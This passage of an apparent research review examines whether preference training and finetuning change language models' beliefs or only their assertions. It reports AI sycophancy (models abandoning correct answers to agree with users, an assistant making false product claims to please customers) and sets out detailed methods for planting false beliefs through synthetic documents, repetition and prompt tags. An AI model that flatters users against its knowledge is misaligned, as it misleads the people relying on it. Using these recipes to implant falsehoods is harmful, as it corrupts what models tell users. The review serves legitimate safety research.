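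A high index also doesn't establish indifference in Frankfurt's sense. In the example, the model that claims nine of the ten statements leaves out one it disbelieves, so its claims match its beliefs as closely as possible for a model that makes nine claims. It has lowered its threshold for making a claim, but its beliefs still affect which claims it makes. The trained Llama-3 model likewise claimed a feature less often when it was absent (67.9%) than when it was present (97.8%), so the facts still had some influence on its replies.

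RLHF might also have taught the model to answer "yes" to the belief question out of habit. That would have brought the measured beliefs closer to the claims and lowered the index. The index rose, so any such habit can't have been strong enough to hide the mismatch between beliefs and claims.

A more serious limit is that the assistant's facts were in the prompt, so the model only had to read the list of features correctly to answer the belief question. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether preference training can change what a model learned earlier and holds in its weights, or whether it can change a model's judgments. For example, the business-plan assistant could have come to treat such a plan as sound while still reading the rent and sales figures accurately.

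The results for unlisted features fit the expectation that a false claim is easier to train when the model is uncertain. The odds of a false positive claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unlisted and about 16-fold when the list showed that it was absent. Liang and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but it is modest compared with either increase. The belief question is also less informative for unlisted features, because a model without the relevant fact could only guess "yes" or "no".

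### What happens inside a sycophantic answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the override itself in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

They then used a method called the logit lens, which converts a model's activity after each layer into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the early layers. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt didn't include the user's opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. With the opinion present, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so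 the late change did not override an answer it had already settled on.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They used only questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly when the user gave a wrong opinion. They ran each question both ways, then copied the model's activity from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, to see where copying restored the correct answer. In the same Llama model, copying began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model started to retrieve an answer only at layer 17. So the opinion was already present when retrieval began, and it biased which answer the model retrieved.

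A small set of attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. The model still had the knowledge and could use it again once the opinion no longer reached the retrieval step. In two other models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

These cases seem closer to indifference than to knowingly saying something false, since the correct answer plays little part in producing the reply. But when the user asked only "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the model's original, correct answer and promoted a new one. This is more like an override in the ordinary sense.

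Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal activity differs between true and false claims even when the model agrees with both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with true claims, such as 18 − 12 = 6, and agreement with false ones, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions associated with the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (cosine about 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.07). Adding the direction for false agreement to the model's activity made it endorse more false claims but hardly affected its agreement with true ones.

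In one set of experiments the model fails to retrieve the correct answer, while in the other its activity distinguishes false agreement from true. Timing may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues examined the model just before it answered, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues measured its activity at the end of a sentence. A model could give the user's answer without retrieving the correct one, and its activity could then reflect the error once the answer is part of the text. The questions also differed in difficulty. The results of Vennemeyer and colleagues' main test describe a mistake, endorsing the test's false claims, that Qwen almost never made without intervention.

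It is uncertain how well these findings apply to praise for a business plan, which is partly a matter of opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user on a factual question, then tested them on matters of opinion. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a Gemma model but only 0.61 in a Llama model, so the Llama model, at least, appears to represent giving in on facts and giving in on opinions differently.

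The way researchers choose their questions creates a larger problem. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Chen et al. and Vennemeyer et al. keep only questions that the model answers correctly without pressure. This is sensible, but it removes any belief shift from the sample, because if a model has come to believe a flattering falsehood, the researchers discard the question as one it doesn't know. These studies therefore show that sycophancy can leave knowledge intact, but not how often preference training changes that knowledge.

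### When the model was unsure

A model that gives in to a user may also have been unsure of its answer. It could pass the test for knowledge by giving the correct option a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the user then argues for the option it gave 0.3, switching to that option may be a reasonable response to new information.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with six open models and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's commercial model. They put each question to an open model 100 times, and to GPT-5.4 50 times, and calculated the entropy of the answers:

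H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits its answers evenly between two. The researchers then had the model answer once more, suggested an additional option, which was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch.

Models switched answers more often when they had been uncertain. On economics questions, the average switch rate was 10.1% where a model had always given the same answer and 37.6% where it had not. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. The gap was smaller on medical diagnosis, with averages of 29.0% and 39.6%, and GPT-5.4's rates were almost the same (16.6% and 18.1%). Yao and colleagues had found that most of their smaller models changed firm answers about as often as uncertain ones, so the difference may depend on the model as well as the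 subject.

Uncertainty therefore explains some of what looks like sycophancy, but usually not most of it. When Guo and colleagues excluded the uncertain questions, the average rate of switching on medical diagnosis fell only from 31.3% to 29.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B abandoned almost half of the diagnoses it had given consistently. Consistency doesn't show that a model knows the answer, however, because it can be consistently wrong, and the researchers did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

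If a model treats the user's opinion as evidence, it should give more weight to an expert's opinion. Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Guo and colleagues, however, found that models gave in more to users who seemed expert and to more plausible suggestions. The models Guo and colleagues tested were mostly larger, which may explain the difference.

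Where models do weigh the source, preference training may affect how much they trust users, without changing any particular belief in advance. The shop's owner could then talk the assistant into believing in the shop, but only for that conversation. Guo and colleagues observed only the models' answers, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.4 came to represent a suggestion as true or merely went along with it.

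### Comparing models before and after training

Comparing an earlier version of a model with a later one avoids discarding beliefs that have shifted. Du and colleagues did this for simple facts, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied parts of the model's activity from the true statement into its processing of the false one and recorded which parts made it answer "true", producing a map of where the model uses the relevant knowledge. The maps for the base and released versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The truth direction was also similar in the two versions.

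Activity copied from the base model into the later version usually still worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that the later training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. This is good evidence that ordinary training after the base stage does little accidental damage to knowledge. But raters had presumably never rewarded the model for saying that Seattle is in France, so the result doesn't show what happens when raters do reward a falsehood.

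Training seems to change how models represent sycophantic lies more than how they represent simple facts. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes were worse at detecting sycophantic lies in the chat version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the base version. The drop was slightly larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59, and Qwen models gave similar results. They suggest that chat models represent their own sycophancy, but differently from other falsehoods. If so, the mismatch between belief and assertion remains and becomes harder to detect. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so it doesn't show whether preference training in particular caused the change.

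Li and colleagues separated the training stages and used neutral questions, with no user to please. They trained three Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter Llama on human preference data, then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer by repeating falsehoods. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25%. Accuracy scores can't distinguish a shift in beliefs from small models simply getting worse at multiple-choice questions, because either would produce more wrong answers.

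Most of that decline came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained with either RLHF's reward model or DPO. Raters' preferences could still have caused it, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on replies that raters had preferred, so the models were already learning human preferences by imitation. These models are old and very small by current standards, so the result gives more reason to repeat the test than evidence about what current systems believe.

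In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to track sycophancy through the training of three more recent open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The effect of fine-tuning varied with the test. It made models less likely to give up correct answers under pressure, but much more likely to protect a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

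By contrast, the shopping assistant's false claims rose by more than 50 percentage points. Liang and colleagues trained their models to satisfy customers when a false claim was often the easiest way to do so. Ordinary preference data covers many tasks, and in many of them the accurate reply is also the preferred one. If the preference stage hardly changes how often a model flatters, the model is less likely to come to believe its flattery at that stage. A small average change could still hide large changes on a few subjects, and Yang and colleagues' benchmarks measure what models say, not what they believe.

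Preference methods can have a stronger effect when developers use them to train a whole character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a dedicated character-training method made models commit more firmly to the trained outlook than lighter methods did.

### Official accounts and warmer voices

The features in the shopping experiment changed from one conversation to the next, so the training did not repeatedly reward the same falsehood. A harder test of whether the original belief survives would be to train a model to give a government's false official account of an event that the government censors. The pretraining data may include accurate reports of the event, but the reward would favour the same false account every time the subject came up.

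Researchers could ask about the event's consequences, such as why hospitals in the city were full that week or why a particular official lost his post. Asking about the event itself again, even in neutral terms, would not be enough, because the training may cover every direct question. A model with an override might give answers that make sense only if the event happened as the reports described, while a model whose belief had shifted should give answers that fit the official account. A refusal would show very little about the model's belief, since either kind of model could refuse.

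Training a model to sound warm is a different case, because it rewards tone and does not favour any particular falsehood. If a warmer model makes more factual errors, researchers need to know which prompts produce them. Errors that appear only when a user is sad or has stated a mistaken belief suggest that the model is sparing the user's feelings. If the same errors appear on plain questions, the training has changed either what the model believes or how well it can retrieve it. Comparing the warm model with one trained the same way on a neutral tone would help separate the effect of warmth from that of further training.

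## Can any training make a model believe something false?

Preference training has so far changed what models say more clearly than what they believe, but experiments show that other kinds of training can readily change beliefs. The most reliable method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a false claim as true. Afterwards, the model can use the claim in unrelated tasks, defend it in an argument and represent it internally much as it represents real facts.

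### Building a world around a claim

Slocum and colleagues begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because changing one fact usually affects others. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of its square, the length of the year might also change, and the description has to specify whether it does.

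A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and generates ideas for specific documents of each kind. It writes these documents, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents and train Llama 3.3 70B to predict all of this text, as in pretraining. Without the ordinary text, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

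They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- False versions of recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
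- Egregious errors, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity.

Only the last three grades can show a belief shift in the strict sense. The model had no earlier belief about events it had never read about, and it often found the false versions plausible before any training.

For comparison, the researchers tried two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the weights that link a subject to an attribute so that, for example, the model links "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F instead of 350°F.

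### Which claims the model came to believe

The table shows how well each method did on the belief-depth tests.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the claim in related tasks | Good, except for egregious claims | Poor | Good, except for egregious claims |
| Keeping it after a warning that recent training was false | Large drop | Poor | Slight drop |
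| Failing to spot it as an error in a text | Poor | Poor | Good, except for the least plausible claims |
| Keeping it through a four-turn debate | Often gives way | Poor | Good for most claims |
| Passing as true on a standard truth probe | Good, except for the most egregious claims | Poor | Good, except for the most egregious claims |

Direct editing often changed one aspect of a claim without changing the rest. Prompting worked much better until someone questioned the claim. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In one test, the researchers planted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then gave each model the warning about its recent training. The prompted model switched to the correct result. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed, with the same margin. In the debate,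 it kept giving reasons why such a narrow win could have had legal effects so quickly.

Longer reasoning also made almost no difference to whether a model rejected a planted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its answer partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one transcript it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. This is weaker evidence of deep belief than it looks because, as the researchers point out, current training may give models little practice in questioning what they believe.

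Training a model to believe in an inverse-cube law of gravity had mixed success. The false law affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, but the model could still identify it as an error in a text. In a harder test, the researchers showed models full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was correct. Models rarely favoured the false account if the claim was egregious. So much other physics depends on the true law of gravity that 40,000 documents probably did not remove most of its support.

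Slocum and colleagues measured each false claim's plausibility before training by giving the model two-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in training's success on most of the tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. The pattern fits the earlier point about log-odds, because a claim that starts with a higher probability needs a smaller shift to be believed.

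The stricter probe, which searches for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths, gave a similar ordering. In a smaller Llama model, it detected none of the planted claims about events after the training data, two of the five false versions of earlier events, and most of the other planted claims.

The model gave up planted beliefs more readily in response to apparent evidence than to argument. It dropped many of them when a simulated web search returned the true account. However, the original model was about as ready to accept the false account when a search returned that, so these reversals seem to reflect a general trust in search results more than any special weakness in planted beliefs. The success rates cover only answers that clearly favored one account, because the automated judge set aside ambiguous ones.

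### Why consistency mattered more than realism

To find out what made the documents work, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones, which contradicted the description in places, referred to the claim only vaguely and had obvious gaps where names should have been. Claude then revised them, aiming for one improvement at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each helped a great deal. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the experts in the documents were famous, invented or absent.

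The training objective suggests why. Suppose a share q of the documents that mention cakes give the temperature as 450°F and the rest give 350°F. If the model assigns probability p to 450°F, its average loss on that word is

L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. If all the documents agree, training keeps pushing p toward 1. If one in five slips back to 350°F, training pushes p toward 0.8. A vague document never gives the temperature, so it doesn't push p in either direction. A missing author's name makes a document look fake but leaves q unchanged, and the formula has no term for the credibility of the source.

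The researchers tested this indifference to credibility by labelling every document, at the top, as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Some labels also listed the false parts. The labels weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly, the model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it used it and learned the claims anyway.

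The researchers also varied how many distinct requests they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse on related tasks and estimates. A model can evidently learn to give a false answer without learning to use it, and one might expect the same pattern from preference training.

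### Repeating a falsehood

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested a method closer to plain repetition. They gave each of 52 well-known facts a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France or a tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote the true and false versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, but did not invent a wider setting in which the false answers would make sense. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on this material alone, and varied the share of false items.

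The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes 30% of responses were ambiguous, since the reported figure was typically 25–35%.

| False share of the training items | Responses giving the false answer | False share of the clear responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 39–47% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about 79–91% |

Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answers replaced the true ones, because the ambiguous share stayed fairly steady while the false share grew. The last column also supports a more modest reading, that the models learned how often each answer appeared in the training data. They gave false answers about as often as the data did, which is roughly what the formula p = q predicts for such a model. With half the items false, the model would be divided between the two answers rather than believe the false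 one. False answers clearly predominated only at the highest doses.

Models often kept their preference for the true answer for a long stretch, then flipped suddenly between one saved version and the next. When the training data contained only false items, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Some of this abruptness may come from the measure, which counts a belief as flipped as soon as the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. A steady rise in the false answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore appear as a single sudden flip.

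The researchers also reversed some of the flips by copying activity from the original model into the retrained one at the last token of the question, one or a few layers at a time. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the harder it was to restore the true one.

Copying the original model's activity into the retrained model restored the right answer best in the last few layers, where that activity already largely contains the original model's answer. The restored answer is therefore weak evidence that the retrained model had kept the fact. Reading the retrained model's own layers is more informative, and the results vary by question. One model still favoured the cheetah over the tiger until layer 26, near the end of its processing. On a question about zebras and okapis, it favoured the wrong animal from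 as early as layer 9.

These beliefs also appear shallower than the ones planted with varied documents. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models became less accurate, but they gave more ambiguous answers rather than settling on the false one as they did in English. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that claims planted in English carried over to Russian and three other languages without loss. Llama 3.3 is at least ten times the size of the Qwen models, so the difference may be due to model size rather than the documents.

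At high doses the training damaged the models more generally. Early in training on false items, a model asked to justify a false answer could give a coherent argument, such as one that helium has four protons (it has two). After about 1,000 steps the answers were still false, but the justifications had turned into loops and fragments. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, but much less in models trained only on true items. So some of what is counted as flipped beliefs at these doses may be a result of this general damage. A developer could miss the damage because scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, mostly held steady.

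### Accepting whatever the prompt supplies

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly half a million documents covering 1,025 facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then tested the model on claims it had not seen.

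The original model often went along with a false claim in the tag, but it almost always cited the prompt as the source. The researchers counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag in its answer or reasoning. In one test, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the trained model wrote that it remembered this founding, then calculated that Apple was 28 years old. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

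Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief using a refinement of the logit lens that converts activity in the middle layers into likely words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false claim in the tag. The trained model averaged 0.013, almost the same as for true claims (0.010).

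The belief was less secure than this near-silence suggests. In a separate test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The trained model asserted the claim at both the start and the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim gave way less under similar pressure. Some of the retreat may be ordinary deference to the user.

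The mismatch arises partly because the training seems to have weakened the falsity signal itself. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the signal also fell, from 1.74 words in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. A low reading may therefore mean that the model has stopped flagging falsehoods in that position, not that it has judged the claim true. The signal also did not predict which claims the model would defend (correlation 0.03). Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the problem was not simply an outdated lens.

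The researchers then added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the tag. This raised the share of conversations in which the belief survived to 55%, and claims with a stronger falsity signal now tended to survive less often (correlation −0.37). But Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward might teach the model only to stop mentioning the tag. Before this stage, a larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on tagged claims about 90% of the time, but acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It seems to have mostly treated the tag as an instruction.

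They also found that planting one false belief with the standard method can make a model more ready to accept others. They asked models whether various made-up things, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original model gave these things an average probability of 0.008 of being real, compared with 0.343 for models trained on documents about a single false fact and 0.116 for the model trained with the tag.

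### What a reward for agreement leaves out

The documents about cakes put the same false temperature into recipes, textbooks and safety rules. A rater who rewards the business-plan assistant for calling a failing shop sound gives it much less detail to support the false claim. The reward makes the praise more likely, but it includes no explanation of where the money for the rent will come from. The experiment with paraphrases suggests that the assistant may learn the verdict well enough to repeat it but use it little in other work.

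The difference would narrow if raters preferred praise that came with reasons. The assistant would then learn to argue that the shop's location will bring in customers, or that the landlord is likely to lower the rent. This preference data would resemble the conversations between a user and an assistant that Slocum and colleagues also tried as training texts. In one, the assistant recommends 450°F to somebody designing a course for apprentice chefs, explains what the heat does to the crust, and cites a standard baking textbook. These conversations planted false beliefs as effectively as documents did when the model learned to predict both sides. They worked less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice in finetuning. Preference training also scores only the replies. In addition, the conversations gave the model finished arguments to imitate,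 while a reward can reinforce an argument only if the model comes up with it.

Arguments chosen to please may also contradict one another. The assistant might tell one owner that a high rent is worth paying for a busy street and tell another that a quiet street builds loyal customers. Each shop also involves a new claim, whereas planting one false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. But thousands of examples could consistently support a general belief, such as that a high rent seldom ruins a shop, or a government's official account of an event.

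Preference training usually has another safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model. In one of their early attempts at reinforcement learning, Sutradhar and Roger found that even a small penalty kept the model from believing the false claim at all, and they removed it from their final method. They tested one training method on a small model, so the result doesn't establish how strong the penalty would need to be to protect a commercial chatbot. A model might also treat flattery as a role it is playing. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend a false claim was true, the model did not believe the claim once they removed the instruction.

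Training can more easily make a model believe a false claim if the claim is plausible. A new shop's success is much easier to believe than a new law of gravity, and the model has no stored knowledge of that shop to contradict it. Preference training therefore seems most likely to shift beliefs on uncertain questions where raters keep rewarding the same conclusion for the same reasons.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of the business-plan assistant on the same number of replies, with equal rewards. One copy would learn to give praise without reasons, and the other to support its praise with the same consistent reasons why shops can survive high rents. The credit officer would then ask both about a shop that neither had seen. If only the copy trained to give reasons told the officer that the shop would probably survive, the arguments would have changed its belief in a way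 that rewarding praise alone did not.

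## When training changes a model's words, do its beliefs follow?

Whether a model's beliefs follow its words depends on the kind of training. In experiments so far, teaching a model to speak in a character's voice has changed its beliefs very little, while training it on bad medical advice has changed its beliefs about history. Whether beliefs follow may also affect the model's other behavior, because models that still disbelieve what they have learned to say seem to give worse answers to unrelated questions.

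### Speaking as Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays Charles Darwin takes on his beliefs. They compared two false claims. In 1882 Darwin would probably have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists then thought filled all of space, but he would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the role only makes the model worse at telling true from false, a truth probe should show both claims moving toward "true". If the model adopts Darwin's outlook, the aether claim should move further.

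They used 120 claims of each kind for each of 15 characters, who ranged from Marie Curie and Richard Nixon to an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. They tried four methods of giving Llama 3.3 70B a character, from lightest to heaviest: describing the character in the prompt, supplying up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, finetuning the model on 300 answers written in character, and putting it through a longer process called character training. For comparison, they finetuned a copy on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment.

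The table compares the three kinds of finetuning. The probe scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

| Training | Movement toward "true" on the probe | False claims defended when challenged | Related questions answered in line with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persona finetuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 (a difference between two kinds of claim) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
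| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (on claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities) | 56% | 82% |

Plain finetuning gave the model a convincing character without changing much of what it treated as true. The model answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked for details such as its name, birthplace and occupation. But the probe's score for false claims that the character would have believed rose only from about 0.38 to 0.43.

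The training data help explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same 300 questions for every character, including who the character was, whether people can truly change, and which smell brought back a memory. Few of the answers can have mentioned the aether, so the finetuning mostly taught a voice. The experiment therefore tests whether learning a character's voice changes a model's beliefs, not whether repeating a falsehood makes a model believe it.

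In one conversation, the finetuned Darwin asserted that the aether carries light, and the user replied that many experts disagreed. The model answered "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim, still in character. This could simply be good acting, since its instructions described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty alone can't explain why the finetuned characters defended 64.9% of the true claims they would have accepted and 14.2% of the false ones.

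What a model says about its identity is a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the character of Lord Voldemort in several ways. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, one refused to help, another suggested restrictive media laws, and a third suggested finding compromising material. Finetuning also doesn't always produce a firmer character than prompting, since a two-sentence prompt produced one at least as firm. The samples were small, and the study measured only behaviour.

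### What character training did

Character training had a larger effect, and it includes a preference-training step, which makes it the nearest available evidence on whether preference training can shift beliefs. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed the version that Sturgeon and colleagues used. It has three stages:

1. A developer writes a "constitution", a list of about ten statements in the first person that describe the character.
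2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts as itself. Direct preference optimisation then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely.
3. The model writes 10,000 reflections on its new character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all of this text.

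In the second stage, the teacher's answer is always preferred because it is in character, not because human raters chose it. But the training has the same form as training on approval, and it also compares replies without checking whether they are true.

The table's 0.124 is not directly comparable to the other two figures. It measures how much further claims the character would have held moved toward "true" than claims the character would have rejected, and it comes from an earlier layer. At the later layer, where Sturgeon and colleagues measured emergent misalignment, the difference was 0.201, and plain persona finetuning scored within 0.04 of zero. The closest equivalent for emergent misalignment, its movement on claims about atrocities minus that on ordinary facts, is about 0.27. Character training therefore comes nearer to emergent misalignment than the table suggests, although, as with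 the earlier checks on this result, the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of probe.

After character training, Llama also gave lower probe scores to modern truths that the character's era rejected, such as continental drift in Darwin's case. It denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The denials alone are weak evidence of a change in belief because the role requires them, but plain finetuning produced no comparable fall in probe scores. The effects were weaker in Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model.

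Sturgeon and colleagues measured beliefs only after all three stages, so their results do not show that the preference step caused the shift. The third stage is at least as likely a cause. In that stage, the model writes thousands of accounts of its own outlook and is then trained on them, which is close to synthetic document finetuning. Maiya and colleagues cite research on that method as one reason for adding the stage.

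The comparison of models with and without the third stage measured only behaviour. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then continued after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the character from the continuation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 after the preference step and 0.95 after the full process, where 1 is perfect. The preference step had evidently taught most of the voice, and the self-written text made it more stable. Running the truth probes on a copy saved between the two stages would show which of them changed the beliefs.

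The shift may also occur only while the model plays the role. Sturgeon and colleagues left the character's instructions in the prompt when they tested the finetuned models, so a model that represents the aether as more real while speaking as Darwin might not do so as an ordinary assistant. Beliefs can be attached to a character in this way. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model acted on the claim only when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3. Similarly, the business-plan assistant might believe in the shop only while playing the owner's adviser.

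### Bad advice and beliefs about history

The model trained on bad medical advice had no historical character to imitate. On open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, about 6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it as coherent but clearly harmful or hostile.

Its beliefs also moved on subjects far from medicine. Probe scores rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities and by 0.27 for statements praising the people responsible. They rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but by only 0.01 for simple factual errors, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. A rise of 0.29 covers less than a third of the gap between the average false statement and the average true one, so it would complete a belief shift only for claims that already scored fairly high.

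The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same number of examples, written in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. This copy defended 3.3% of the false claims in her outlook, while a misaligned model defended 45.8% of its own false claims.

They also found that the misaligned Llama model defended false statements more often than true ones, 56% against 35%, and took this as evidence of commitment to the falsehoods. That reading is doubtful, because the 56% covers all 13 subjects, including ordinary facts on which the probe had barely moved. Across the subjects, how often the model defended a falsehood was only weakly related to how far the probe had moved (a correlation of about 0.47, which could be due to chance). Its use of a claim in related answers was unrelated to the probe's movement.

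The 56% and the 35% have a simpler explanation than a change in belief. A model that has learned to give bad answers could stand by a false statement and retreat from a true one because both leave the user with the wrong answer. The probe is therefore better evidence that some beliefs changed. It supports a change in beliefs about atrocities and conspiracy theories, but not a general loss of the ability to tell true from false.

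### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so either property could explain why training on it makes a model worse. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of falsehood by training models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sport.

The researchers had the model write wrong answers to each question and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. A trivia answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then finetuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B on answers from each level and asked the copies open-ended questions on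 unrelated subjects.

In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The other subjects showed the same trend. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, so the models had not simply lost their general abilities.

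Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the trained models' beliefs in several ways and got conflicting results. When the models answered freely, they gave the kind of wrong answers they had been trained on. When they chose from six options, they still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On a truth probe, however, the wrong answers became harder to separate from the true ones as the training answers got worse. The researchers call this conflict "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

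The multiple-choice results look like an override, since the models had learned to write false answers but could still pick out the true ones. The probe results look more like the start of a belief shift. But a probe can also lose accuracy when training rotates the truth direction, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotates it considerably. The most misaligned models would then show the weakest separation even if their beliefs had not changed.

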